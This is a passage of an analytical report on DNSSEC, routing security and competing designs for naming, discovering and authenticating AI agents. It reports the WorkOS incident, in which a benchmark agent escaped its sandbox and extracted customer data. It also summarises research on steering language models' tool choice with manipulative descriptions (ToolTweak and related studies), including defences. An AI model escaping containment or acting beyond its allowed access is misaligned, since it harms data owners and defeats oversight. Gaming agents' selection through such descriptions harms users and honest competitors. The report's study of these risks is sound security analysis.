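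The figures fit that account but don't establish it. The largest cloud companies could easily automate the upkeep, yet four fifths of them don't sign, which looks more like a lack of demand. Their customers rarely ask for DNSSEC, and their sites already use HTTPS. Barbara Jantzen, whose argument about reputation the article criticises, replied in a comment that she had never blamed reputation alone and was also working on automation.

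Discounts have worked where a registry could offer them to companies that manage many domains. The Swedish and Dutch registries gave registrars a small discount for each signed domain, and more than half of the names under .se and .nl are now signed. A few cents matter little to the owner of one domain but add up for a registrar with half a million, which can automate signing and turn it on for all its customers. Researchers who examined the two zones in 2018 found that the discounts had increased the number of signed domains but not always the quality of the signing, as some operators neglected to replace their keys.

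Government orders have had similar but slower effects. In August 2008, a month after the announcement of Kaminsky's attack, the US government told federal agencies to sign their domains by the end of 2009. Most missed the deadline, but the great majority eventually signed. In ARIN's region, the share of government organisations registered for the RPKI rose from 7.6% to 20.0% between early 2025 and early 2026.

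A few large organisations can change the totals quickly, as they did in China. Between April and July 2026, ROA coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81%, which raised coverage in the whole APNIC region from 55% to 77%. CNNIC, the national internet registry, published the records for the big carriers. According to Kentik, the number of separate authorisations it published grew from 2,336 to 95,535, and a single ROA for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The data don't show what prompted the work to start in April.

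ROAs have spread more widely than DNSSEC, and the combination of low upkeep and bulk deployment explains this better than fear of outages does. A registry or carrier can create ROAs for thousands of prefixes at once. Bulk signing of domains happens mainly where a registrar or hosting company has a reason to do it for all its customers.

### Why checking routes is harder to sell

A large carrier's decision to check routes can also protect many other networks. Donnini reports in *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* that the Italian carrier Sparkle, one of the world's largest transit providers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026. Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada also reject them. Kentik finds that an invalid route rarely reaches more than a third of the internet, because carriers of this size refuse to pass it on. So an address holder can get a good deal of protection from its ROA even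 though only about one network in twenty checks routes itself.

A network that checks routes benefits less from doing so. When it rejects a false route to Northline, it mainly protects Northline and the customers trying to reach it. If it rejects a genuine route by mistake, its own customers complain. APNIC lists similar concerns among operators. Some fear losing traffic, some have old systems for setting up customers, and some know that their customers' ROAs are incomplete.

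Large operators tried to solve this through a voluntary scheme called MANRS, whose members promise to register their routes and filter out false routes announced by their customers. Clark and colleagues report that by May 2023 member internet providers and content networks made up less than 1.5% of the world's networks, and that 16% of member internet providers had failed the filtering requirement in an earlier check. Members bear the burden of complying, but membership doesn't make their own customers measurably safer.

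Clark and colleagues would change this by having neighbouring providers form a connected zone in which every member verifies its customers' announcements. Customers' false routes could not then enter the zone, and networks that buy access from a member would be protected from false routes originating inside it. This would give customers a reason to prefer member providers, so the providers that do the checking would receive part of the benefit. The scheme would still depend on regular audits, which MANRS has found difficult.

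### How HTTPS passed the tipping point

Encrypted websites were once in a similar position to signed domains. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 website certificates in 2006, when there were 40 million names under .com. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and the owner had to install it by hand. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but few sites other than shops and banks adopted it.

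Over the following decade, HTTPS became easier to adopt and websites had more reason to adopt it. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates that web servers could request and renew automatically. Meanwhile, browser makers reserved new features, such as access to a visitor's location, for encrypted sites, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". In Firefox, the encrypted share of page loads rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% in 2020. Because the two changes happened together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise.

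HTTPS also had an advantage that DNSSEC lacks. Every major browser already checked certificates, so a site owner did not have to wait for visitors to adopt anything. In the terms of the example, *s* was close to 100% from the first day. Browsers don't check DNSSEC signatures, and visitors see no difference between a signed domain and an unsigned one.

For a long time, though, browsers could not require encryption. Refusing all HTTP sites would have cut users off from most of the web, so browsers had to accept them, and an attacker could exploit this by offering a fake site over HTTP. Refusing HTTP became practical only once nearly all sites had adopted encryption. In 2025, Google announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public HTTP site, and that it planned to make this the default in October 2026. By the time of the announcement, 95% to 99% of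 the pages Chrome loaded were encrypted.

### Automating DNSSEC

The DNS community now wants to do for DS records what Let's Encrypt did for certificates. Sheng and Thomassen, in *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, set out rules for this, which the IETF published in July 2026 as RFC 10026. A routine key change would go like this:

1. Northline's DNS provider creates a new key and publishes a request in Northline's own zone that describes the DS record it wants. It signs the request with a key that resolvers already accept.
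2. The registry or registrar verifies the signature and checks that all of Northline's name servers give the same request.
3. It tests whether resolvers could still verify the zone after the change. If they couldn't, it must cancel the update.
4. It publishes the new DS record with a time to live of only 5 to 15 minutes, and returns to the normal value some days later.

The test in step 3 should catch many of the mistakes that have taken domains offline. The short lifetime in step 4 would have cut an outage like Slack's from a day to minutes. A domain signing for the first time has no trusted key, so its DNS provider vouches for the request through a signed domain of its own.

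Updates continue even if the owner has put an ordinary lock on the registration. Sheng and Thomassen argue that such locks protect against accidents and intruders, whereas these requests carry a valid signature. A forgotten lock that blocks a key change could also leave the domain unreachable.

Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Czechia and Sweden, already run such automation. APNIC notes that most of them are in European countries where DNSSEC adoption is high. This is encouraging but weak evidence that automation alone raises adoption, since Sweden had also paid for signatures. The larger test, on .com and other generic endings, has yet to begin, and their registries need ICANN's approval. .com alone has 159.4 million names, or 42% of all domains.

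### Is DNSSEC worth its cost?

Critics doubt that DNSSEC is worth having even when it is automated. Geoff Huston, who measured the effects of the 2018 root key change, asked in 2024 whether it was time to give up on it. A forged address usually leads to a site without a valid certificate, which triggers a browser warning, and random ports have already made forgery harder. Most users' devices still rely on a resolver to check signatures. Mistakes in signing can also take a domain offline and have caused many well-known outages, while confirmed cases of cache poisoning are rare.

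These are good arguments for a site that only serves web pages, but they are weaker for other services. Mail servers often deliver messages without insisting on a valid certificate, and DKIM publishes in DNS the keys that receivers use to verify email. An attacker who forges DNS answers can therefore redirect mail or make a forged message pass the check. The argument from certificates is also circular, because an attacker who deceives a CA's resolver can get a valid certificate, and visitors then see no warning.

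This last point has mattered more since March 2026, when CAs had to start checking DNSSEC. Before then, a domain owner's benefit from signing depended mostly on the share of users whose resolvers check signatures. Now that all public CAs have to check, signing helps protect the owner against attacks on the CA's own lookup from the first day, whatever resolvers visitors use. This moves part of DNSSEC's benefit from the second column of the example towards the first.

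APNIC's article acknowledges that DNSSEC has a sad history of breakages but argues that anyone who wants it should be able to get it easily. That seems the right standard. DNSSEC is worthwhile for Northline even if attacks are rare, provided its DNS provider signs and changes keys automatically, because it then adds almost no work. But if Northline would have to coordinate keys by hand across two providers and a registrar, its own mistakes may well be a greater danger than an attack.

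### Two directories that few people consulted

Making information easy to publish doesn't help if nobody reads it. In 2000 IBM, Microsoft and the software company Ariba launched UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a standard for directories of web services, which are programs that other companies' software can call over the internet. IBM, Microsoft and later SAP ran copies of a free public registry, the UDDI Business Registry. A company's software was supposed to find a supplier there, read how to connect to the supplier's service, and start doing business.

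The operators closed the registry in January 2006, saying that it had achieved its purpose of testing the standard and held more than 50,000 entries. But surveys had found that many entries were incomplete or pointed to services that no longer worked. Anyone could add an entry, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it was still accurate. Buyers had little reason to search among dead entries, and because few buyers searched, firms had little reason to update them.

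Companies also chose suppliers through contracts and personal contacts, which a directory entry could not replace. UDDI software lasted longer inside companies, where an administrator maintained the entries and users already had reasons to trust the services.

Namecoin, launched in 2011, tried to replace the authorities that run DNS with a blockchain derived from Bitcoin. Anyone could claim an unused name ending in .bit for a small fee, and the shared ledger recorded who had claimed it first. However, ordinary browsers needed extra software to open .bit sites. TheDomains' *Why Namecoin never took off* (2015) quotes Michael Dean, once one of the project's leading promoters, who thought that fewer than 5,000 people had set up their computers to view them. He knew of about 30 developed sites, all copies of sites at ordinary addresses, and about half were his own.

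A company gained almost nothing from a Namecoin name because so few people could use it, but a speculator could buy thousands of names for very little in the hope that Namecoin would catch on. *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle* (Bonneau, 2015) reports that four major squatters had claimed more than 100,000 names. Of about 120,000 registered names, the paper identifies only 28 that were not squatted and had real content, and it reports hardly any sign that people were buying names from each other.

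Let's Encrypt's certificates cost even less than Namecoin's names, but hoarding them would be pointless because Let's Encrypt issues one only to someone who already controls the domain. The certificates also work in the browsers that visitors already have.

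## Designs for naming and locating AI agents

Designers of lookup systems for AI agents can start a new directory and hope that people use it, or they can add agent records to DNS, which networked programs already use. The designers of UDDI and Namecoin faced the same choice. By late 2026, projects of both kinds were active. Jimenez and colleagues compared fifteen discovery mechanisms in July and found that none suits all five of the settings they considered, which range from a fixed set of agents to a search of the whole internet.

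### Records in the owner's own zone

The simplest designs put agent records in the owner's DNS zone. DNS-AID (DNS for AI Discovery) uses an existing record type called SVCB, for "service binding", which can hold a server's name and details of how to connect to it. The carrier Northline would publish one in a reserved branch of its domain, and the furniture maker's purchasing agent would use it like this:

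1. It asks its resolver for the SVCB record at a name such as `_booking._agents.northline.example`.
2. The resolver fetches the record and checks its DNSSEC signature.
3. The purchasing agent reads where the booking agent accepts messages and where to find further details.
4. It looks up a second record, called TLSA, which contains a hash of the booking agent's certificate.
5. It fetches the further details, connects, and compares the server's certificate with the hash.

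The TLSA record is part of the DANE standard (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities). It could have helped in the Virtualizor hijack, where the attacker had a valid certificate from Let's Encrypt. If Virtualizor had published the hash of its real certificate in a TLSA record in a signed zone, a client that checked the attacker's certificate against that hash would have refused the connection.

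Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) at Verisign, which runs .com, object to the number of lookups. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* argues that one DNS record can hold the address, the protocol, a short list of capabilities and the certificate hash, so the purchasing agent would need only one question and one answer before connecting. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, which the same four people wrote for CircleID in September, presents a draft standard along these lines.

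DNSid has the narrower purpose of establishing who is accountable for an agent. Ihsanullah (2026) proposes it in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* on behalf of Identity Digital, which runs many domain endings. Each agent gets a name under its owner's domain, such as booking.northline.example. The purchasing agent fetches a signed text record at `_dnsid` beneath that name. According to the April draft, *DNSid* (2026), such records point to the agent's keys, a log of its history and its current status.

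According to TechIntelPro's *Identity Digital Launches DNSid Identity Standard for AI Agents*, DNSid does not authenticate agents. The purchasing agent still needs another protocol to check whether the program it is talking to holds one of Northline's keys.

### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) adds certificates and a public log to DNS. It began at the domain registrar GoDaddy and became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for it: the danger of lookalike domains, and the fact that a supplier can pass a security audit, then quietly change the model behind its agent.

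To make such changes visible, ANS includes a version number in the name, as in ans://v1.0.0.booking.northline.example. Any change to the software or its capabilities requires a new version and a new registration, which works as follows:

1. Northline sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, version and address.
2. The authority checks that Northline controls the domain, using the same kind of token test as a CA.
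3. Northline receives an identity certificate for the versioned name from a private CA. It also needs an ordinary website certificate, which can be one it already has.
4. The authority enters the registration in an append-only transparency log.
5. Northline publishes DNS records that give the agent's location, the address of the log entry and the hash of the website certificate.

The purchasing agent reads these records, chooses the highest version that uses its protocol and connects. It can then make up to three checks, which Courtney and colleagues arrange in tiers. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check, Silver adds a check of the hash in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log entry. The tier depends on what the client checked, so two clients may reach different tiers with the same agent.

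ANS also lets an agent identify itself when it calls another. If Northline's agent contacts a warehouse's agent, it presents its identity certificate, which the warehouse's server verifies against the private CA.

The Agent Name Service project is young. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), it has eleven supporting organisations and a specification in seven documents, but these are still drafts according to the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance found the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration.

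### A new index and a directory of hashes

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes NANDA, an index for an internet with billions of agents that move between servers within milliseconds. For each agent, the index stores a short signed record with links and a time limit. A purchasing agent looks up another agent's record by its identifier and follows one of the links to a longer signed file, called AgentFacts. This file lists the other agent's capabilities, its current addresses and any credentials others have issued to it. The purchasing agent verifies the file and picks an address.

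Northline could edit its AgentFacts every few seconds without changing the index. Raskar and colleagues aim for revocation in under a second, but they report no trial of it at internet scale.

AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, from Cisco, uses a distributed hash table like the ones in BitTorrent. The purchasing agent queries it with terms from a fixed list of skills. The table returns the hashes of matching records, which serve as their identifiers, and the addresses of servers that store them. The agent downloads a record and checks that its hash matches the identifier, so no server can alter the record unnoticed.

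This content addressing leaves two gaps. A fraudster's record for "Northline Freight" also matches its own hash, so a match doesn't show who wrote the record. And when Northline changes its address, the new record has a new hash while the old one still verifies, so the purchasing agent needs another way to tell which is current. Jimenez and colleagues list no trust mechanism for the directory, but by November it could verify ANS identities, which fills the first gap for agents that have them. An attacker could still hide a record by surrounding it with false nodes, as researchers found in a file-storage network with a similar table.

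### The MCP Registry

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools that run on other programs, called MCP servers. The protocol has no way to find a server, so users had to enter each address by hand. The MCP Registry is a central catalogue of public servers.

If Northline offered its booking service as an MCP server, it would first use a GitHub account, a DNS record or a file on its website to prove that it controls the name it wants to publish under. The purchasing agent's software would then download Northline's entry and connect to the address in it.

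The registry checks the publisher once for all clients, which is convenient for small ones. But clients see only the result, so unless Northline also signs its entry with a key they can verify independently, they have to trust the registry to have checked properly and kept the entry unchanged.

### The state of the standards

Most of these designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. The April draft of ANS expired on 15 October 2026, and the project now develops its specification at the Linux Foundation. The DNSid draft expires on 31 December. The foundation behind A2A and MCP has announced a common format for agent and server descriptions, but had not published a specification by July.

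On 21 July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group called DAWN. Jimenez and colleagues expand the name as "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", but the session's page uses a narrower title, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026). Participants could not agree on the group's scope.

The IETF minutes (2026) record the main disputes. Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to limit the work to discovery within one organisation because he considered discovery across the whole internet unsolvable. Jari Arkko, one of Jimenez's co-authors, suggested limiting it to discovering something from a party that is already known and trusted. Either limit would exclude the furniture maker, which needs a carrier it has never dealt with.

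The proposal also put trust out of scope. Usama Sardar objected that this made little sense, because an internet-wide search may find malicious agents. Eric Rescorla, who edited the current TLS encryption standard, called the question of whether to use DNS "comically premature". Steven Mih asked the group to consider agents without domain names. Raskar, whose design is an alternative to DNS, argued for a hybrid in which different parties could maintain an agent's identity, its description and the running program.

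Éric Vyncke, the IETF area director responsible for the session, was unsure at its close whether a working group would follow. He had outlined a timetable under which one could be ready for the November meeting in San Francisco. It is not yet clear whether that meeting made progress toward a charter.

### Would signed records make discovery safe?

Verisign's authors argue that DNS, together with DNSSEC and DANE, already provides integrity and a way to establish trust. A stronger version of this argument holds that signed agent records make discovery safe. It needs three premises:

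1. The zone that holds the agent's record is signed, with an unbroken chain to the root.
2. The agent making the lookup learns whether the signatures are valid.
3. Whoever controls the domain is a principal who can be held to account for the agent.

The first premise is false for most domains, since only about 7% had a complete DNSSEC chain in 2025. Agent operators may be more likely to have one, because many will set up new names and can choose a provider that signs automatically. DNS-AID requires DNSSEC, which would make the premise true for everyone who complies but would exclude most existing domains until they sign. ANS doesn't require it. Its authority checks for DNSSEC during registration, but only warns the owner if it is missing.

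The second premise also fails for many lookups. Resolvers that check signatures served about 36% of users in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to agents, which often run in data centres with their own resolvers. An agent that doesn't check signatures itself has to trust the result it receives, even when the resolver checks them. Developers can solve this by including a validating resolver in the agent's software, which makes this premise the easiest of the three to fix.

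The third premise is the weakest. A domain's public registration data often omits the owner's name, and a fraudster can supply invented details. The agent's address may also be under someone else's domain. If Northline rents its booking agent from a software company and the agent's address is northline.agents.example, DNSSEC leads to the software company. Courtney and colleagues recognise this problem. In ANS, the provider identifier names whoever controls the domain, and a separate optional field can hold the tenant's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code from a worldwide register of organisations.

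LEIs are public, so anyone could copy Northline's into a registration. The LEI field is useful only if the registration authority verifies that the applicant is that organisation. The same kind of check failed in the LACNIC hijack.

Discovery would not be safe even if all three premises held, because the accountable owner might be the wrong company or one that keeps deposits.

### Do agents change too fast for DNS?

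The case for a new index such as NANDA rests on another argument:

1. The facts that a caller needs about an agent can change within seconds.
2. Those facts have to be in DNS records.
3. DNS can't spread changes that quickly, because resolvers cache answers.

If all three are true, DNS is unsuitable for agents.

Seethiraju and colleagues offer the largest set of measurements on this, although it mostly concerns size. They asked whether one DNS response could hold everything a caller needs before connecting. There were too few live agents to measure, so they substituted the lengths of addresses from 119,757 service endpoints in a public catalogue and the names of tools from the source code of 62,739 indexed MCP server entries. Their software could detect a tool declaration in only 13,607 (21.7%) of the MCP server entries.

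The size estimate uses the 90th percentile of each quantity, a high but not extreme value. This was 108 bytes for endpoint addresses. For servers with tools, it was 19 tools per server and 26 characters per tool name, so the estimate allows 19 × 26 = 494 bytes for capabilities.

| Part of the response | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Address of the agent | 108 |
| Names of its capabilities | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
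| DNSSEC signature (RSA) | 296 |
| Certificate hash | 35 |
| DNS header, names and other fields | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

Operators try to keep DNS responses below 1,232 bytes so that they fit in one packet, and the total leaves 206 bytes to spare. If everything else stayed the same, capabilities could take up to 700 bytes. That is enough for 95% of the servers with tools, whose lists took up to 572 characters. The top 1% needed at least 1,918 characters, and the longest list had 15,065. DNS can send larger responses over a different transport, but this takes extra steps and occasionally fails.

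The study therefore shows that most such descriptions could fit in DNS, but not how often they change, because Seethiraju and colleagues looked at source code at only one point in time. They say only that owners can control freshness by choosing a suitable time to live. Testing the first premise would require collecting the same entries repeatedly and counting the differences.

The first premise is probably true of some facts. Northline's free truck space changes by the minute, but its domain, keys and list of services may stay the same for months. The second premise fails because the purchasing agent can ask for prices and truck space after it connects, and it can fetch an agent card directly from Northline's server. NANDA also separates the two kinds of facts, keeping stable links in the index and details that change in a separate file. Its index records have a time limit too, so the third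 premise would apply to NANDA if the index held the changing facts.

The stronger concern about caching is that it delays revocation. If a thief steals the key of Northline's agent, callers should stop trusting that key at once. The example records in the ANS draft have a time to live of 3,600 seconds, so a resolver could serve an outdated record for up to an hour. A limit of 60 seconds would cut the delay to a minute at most, but a busy resolver would have to fetch the record up to 60 times as often. ANS also allows callers to check an agent's current status directly with the log, which they can do before large payments.

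Agents that change often may strain ANS's registration capacity, because each software change needs a new registration. The draft sets a capacity target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an authority. At that rate, an authority could serve 24,000 agents if each changed once a day.

### What the designs would have stopped

The table compares the designs on the first three of the five questions and on four kinds of past attack. Its entries are for a booking agent whose address is under Northline's own domain and a client that makes every check each design offers. "Signed DNS" covers DNS-AID and Verisign's single record.

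| | Signed DNS | ANS | NANDA | AGNTCY | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Yes | Yes | Yes, by signature | Text intact, author unknown | Depends on the registry |
| Authority | Over the domain | Over the domain | Depends on who vouches for the key | Only with ANS | Checked at publication |
| Delivery | Certificate and hash | Certificate and hash | Certificate only | Certificate only | Certificate only |
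| Cache poisoning | Stopped by signatures | Stopped by signatures | Stopped by certificate | Stopped by certificate | Stopped by certificate |
| Registrar account hijack | Succeeds | Succeeds, but leaves a log entry | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Route hijack with a valid certificate | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Bad registry | Parent zone could replace the keys | Could forge callers' identities | Could hide or redirect agents | Could hide records | Could redirect agents |

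"Stopped" means the impostor gets no booking, though the request may still fail to reach Northline. In the last three columns, a route hijack would also be stopped if the record contained a public key and the client made the server prove it held the matching private key.

None of the designs stops someone who has taken over Northline's registrar account and can replace its DNSSEC keys. ANS may even make Northline's position worse for a time. The thief can pass the domain check and register a new version under a different provider identifier. The draft treats this as a change of control and requires the authority to revoke Northline's earlier registration, which would be right if the domain had been sold rather than stolen. Northline can find the thief's entry if it monitors the log.

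A dishonest registration authority can't edit Northline's zone, so it can't easily redirect customers who check the hash there. It could more easily help someone impersonate Northline when calling other companies. A warehouse's server that follows the basic procedure relies on the private CA to verify a caller's identity certificate, and the authority could have that CA issue a certificate in Northline's name. The log should expose this, but Courtney and colleagues concede that the guarantee doesn't hold if the authority and the log's operator collude. At present one company may run both. The main remedy they propose is to publish the log's hashes regularly on an outside ledger that neither controls.

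The entries in the ANS column also depend on every check being available. If Northline's zone is unsigned, the client can't use the hash in DNS and falls back to the ordinary certificate check. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to the certificate and DNS, and records the downgrade. An attacker could hijack the route to an agent in an unsigned zone, obtain a valid certificate and flood the log's servers with junk traffic. The client would then have only the certificate check, which the attacker can pass.

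Designs fail open like this because the alternative is an outage, as it was for resolvers with an old root key. Clients can avoid failing open by setting the required tier before they connect. A purchasing agent could accept Bronze for a price list but require Gold before it pays a deposit. Its principal would then have to accept losing some bookings whenever the log was down.

### An agent that nobody could trace

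All these designs help an agent find a party it is looking for, but the software company WorkOS had to identify an agent that had arrived uninvited. On 30 October 2026 its staff noticed unusually many queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal sales tool. Someone had taken contact details, account histories and summaries of customer conversations.

WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), appeared on 2 November. It described an AI-assisted attack framework and linked to reports of such tools being used in real intrusions. A security researcher then wrote to WorkOS and took responsibility. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the researcher had been running a cybersecurity benchmark with a framework called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. An outside forensics firm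 matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs. The researcher said the data had been deleted and not shared.

CircleID presents the case as an example of the gap that ANS and DNSid are meant to fill, because the agent carried nothing to show who was responsible for it. If every request had included a name traceable to the researcher, WorkOS could have called on 30 October and learned that the incident was an accident, which might have saved the company a few days.

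The agent was never supposed to contact outside systems, so the researcher had no reason to give it a public identity. The sales tool did not require one. According to WorkOS, the tool was exposed to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. It had no rate limit, and monitoring missed the first access on 25 October. Requiring a verified identity would have kept the agent out, but a strong password would have been enough.

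A malicious operator would leave the record out, much as hostile Tor operators don't declare their relays as a family. Voluntary records would mostly help to trace accidents caused by careful people. They could do more if test environments attached an owner's name to all outgoing traffic by default, so that the name was already there when an agent escaped. DNSid and ANS could supply the name, but neither requires anyone to use it.

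### Who profits from the names

According to CircleID's full headline, the domain industry would also like to sell every agent its name. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that earn money from domains have an interest in a rule that every agent needs one. ANS came from a registrar, DNSid from a company that runs domain endings, and the proposal for new record types from the operator of .com. GoDaddy already offers Agent Identity, a product built on ANS, and runs its own registry of agents.

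Part of the reply is that ANS now has neutral governance. The Linux Foundation governs it through a technical committee, and its supporters include Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce as well as companies in the domain business. The specification lets any organisation run a registration authority or a log. A simpler reply is that an owner can create names under an existing domain at no charge, so Northline could name a thousand agents under northline.example without buying another domain.

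This answers the criticism about selling names better than the criticism about control. The profitable part may be the services around a name, such as registration, certificates and monitoring. As long as there is only one registration authority, the ANS software installs that authority's private CA as a trust anchor, so neutral control of the specification doesn't settle who controls the trust anchor. The arrangement for competing authorities is still listed as future work. The commercial interest is also a reason to read Verisign's study with care, because the study tests DNS on size, where DNS does well, and leaves the number and speed of lookups for later.

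## Choosing an agent by its description

DNS-AID, ANS and similar designs work best when the caller has already chosen an agent. The furniture maker's purchasing agent has only a task, getting twelve pallets from Gdańsk to Lyon by Friday, so it has to search by capability and then choose among unfamiliar agents, mostly by reading their self-descriptions.

### A lookup has a right answer

A lookup by exact name has one right answer. For northline.example, that answer is whatever Northline last published there, and Northline can sign it in advance.

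Nobody has authority over the answer to a search for "pallet freight, Poland to France" in the way Northline has authority over its name. The result depends on which agents the registry has indexed, how it scores them and how the buyer words the request. A registry could sign its list of results, but this would prove only that it returned those carriers in that order. If it also published its index and scoring rule, outsiders could confirm that it had followed the rule, but not that the rule puts good carriers first. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent discovery, lets a search node attach a proof to its response but warns that semantic scores "cannot replace trusted evidence".

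An attacker can reach the top of a ranking just by writing a description that scores well, and every signature will still verify.

### How a capability search works

In June 2026, Google and industry partners announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), an open specification for this kind of search. The August 2026 version, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), is still a proposal. Most language models choose a tool by reading the descriptions of all the available tools, which becomes impossible when there are thousands. ARD therefore moves most of the selection to a search service outside the model.

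The draft of May 2026, by Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, describes a process that would work like this for Northline:

1. Northline publishes a catalogue file at a fixed path on its domain. Each entry has an identifier that contains the domain, a display name, a type and usually a link to the full agent record. Northline can add a description and a few sample requests, such as "ship pallets to France".
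2. A registry crawls such files, much as a search engine crawls web pages. It can turn the sample requests into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.
3. The purchasing agent sends its request in ordinary language. It can add filters, for example for agents that list a particular security audit.
4. The registry returns the matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. It can also include results from other registries, or refer the purchasing agent to them.
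5. The purchasing agent chooses an entry and connects to that agent.

(Some details have changed since May. According to Ora's *About the directory*, for example, the catalogue file now has a different path.)

Northline writes nearly all the text that the registry scores. The format lets a publisher add sample requests for jobs it can't do. A filter for a security audit finds entries that list one, but someone still has to open the audit report and check it. The draft leaves the scoring method to each registry and forbids clients from treating the score as a rating of trust or safety.

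ARD does require a check on publishers. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a registry must verify that the domain in an identifier hosts the catalogue or has a cryptographic link to it. A fraudster therefore can't use Northline's domain in the identifier for a catalogue hosted elsewhere. But a lookalike domain still passes, because the registry verifies only control of the domain, not whether the description is true.

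The check is also awkward for people who publish on someone else's domain. In one of the May draft's examples, a developer, Alice, hosts a catalogue on GitHub's pages but uses an identifier under Hugging Face's domain, with no cryptographic link between the two. The rule in the FAQ seems to exclude her. If she hosted the catalogue at Hugging Face, the domain would identify Hugging Face, not Alice.

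Signatures are optional in ARD. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that a signature proves little if whoever can alter the catalogue can also replace the key that verifies it. Agent Community's *ARD Finds the Agent, AID Proves It* (2026) recommends publishing the key in DNS and having the agent sign a fresh challenge with it. Agent Community has an interest in this advice because it promotes a specification that works this way, but its summary that "Ranking is not proof" is fair. The method proves that an agent belongs to a domain, but a buyer still has to decide which domain to deal with.

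The FAQ acknowledges that trust comes from how a registry selects its entries, not from the protocol, and argues that a bad actor can't get into a registry that did not choose to index it. That is true of a company's vetted list, but a public registry that crawls every catalogue it finds has in effect chosen to index everyone. The furniture maker may need a registry that broad to find a carrier.

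### How wording changes a model's choice

Researchers have tested how language models choose between services that do the same job. Most of the experiments used software tools instead of agents, but the choice is similar. The model sees a tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it needs), but can't inspect how the tool works.

Models have preferences even when nobody is trying to influence them. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of tools with the same function and description. It correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. (It could call both.) Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, rotated the order to cancel this effect. They tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable services, with 100 requests per group, and measured the bias as

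½ (|*P*<sub>1</sub> − 1/5| + … + |*P*<sub>5</sub> − 1/5|)

where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of requests that went to service *i*. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to another service to make the split even. It averaged between 25% and 37%, depending on the model. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning.

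Deliberate edits had much larger effects. Faghih and colleagues edited a tool's description by adding a sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it. They then gave models both the edited and original versions, testing both orders. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool about 7.5 times as often as the original, and for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was 7.8. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Other edits worked on only one of the two. An unverified statement that Google had developed the tool made GPT-4.1 use it 1.43 times as often as the original, but had no effect on Qwen.

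In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the editing by having a language model rewrite a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using feedback on how often the target model chose it over four competitors. An even split of choices would give each tool 20%. They also tested a defence in which the target model first paraphrased every description in neutral language, then let the attacker practise against that defence.

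| Target model | Share after the attack | With paraphrasing | After practice against paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Paraphrasing worked better against crude praise. A fixed block of promotional text had given the tool 89.4% of Grok's choices, and paraphrasing cut this to 22.7%. Sneh and colleagues also tested whether a filter could recognise manipulated descriptions by how predictable their wording was. It could not, because manipulated and honest descriptions had almost the same range of scores. The manipulated ones were usually longer, so a filter that also considers length might do better.

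These were models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests changed one field at a time and made no false claims. When one of two email tools called its recipient field "recipient_id" instead of "to", its share of the choices fell to between 1% and 10%. Calling the field "receiver" left the tool with 35% to 51%.

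This is partly sensible, since "recipient_id" suggests an internal number rather than an email address. When a request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool even when it came second in the list. But an honest carrier may still lose business because of how it labels the fields in a form, and a filter for false claims would miss some ways of steering a model.

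The experiments probably overstate how easily a seller could steer a real purchase. The models had little information besides the text, and Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. A purchasing agent can compare prices and ask questions before buying. The competing tools were also meant to be equally good, so these tests measure lost business for competitors, not harm to the user.

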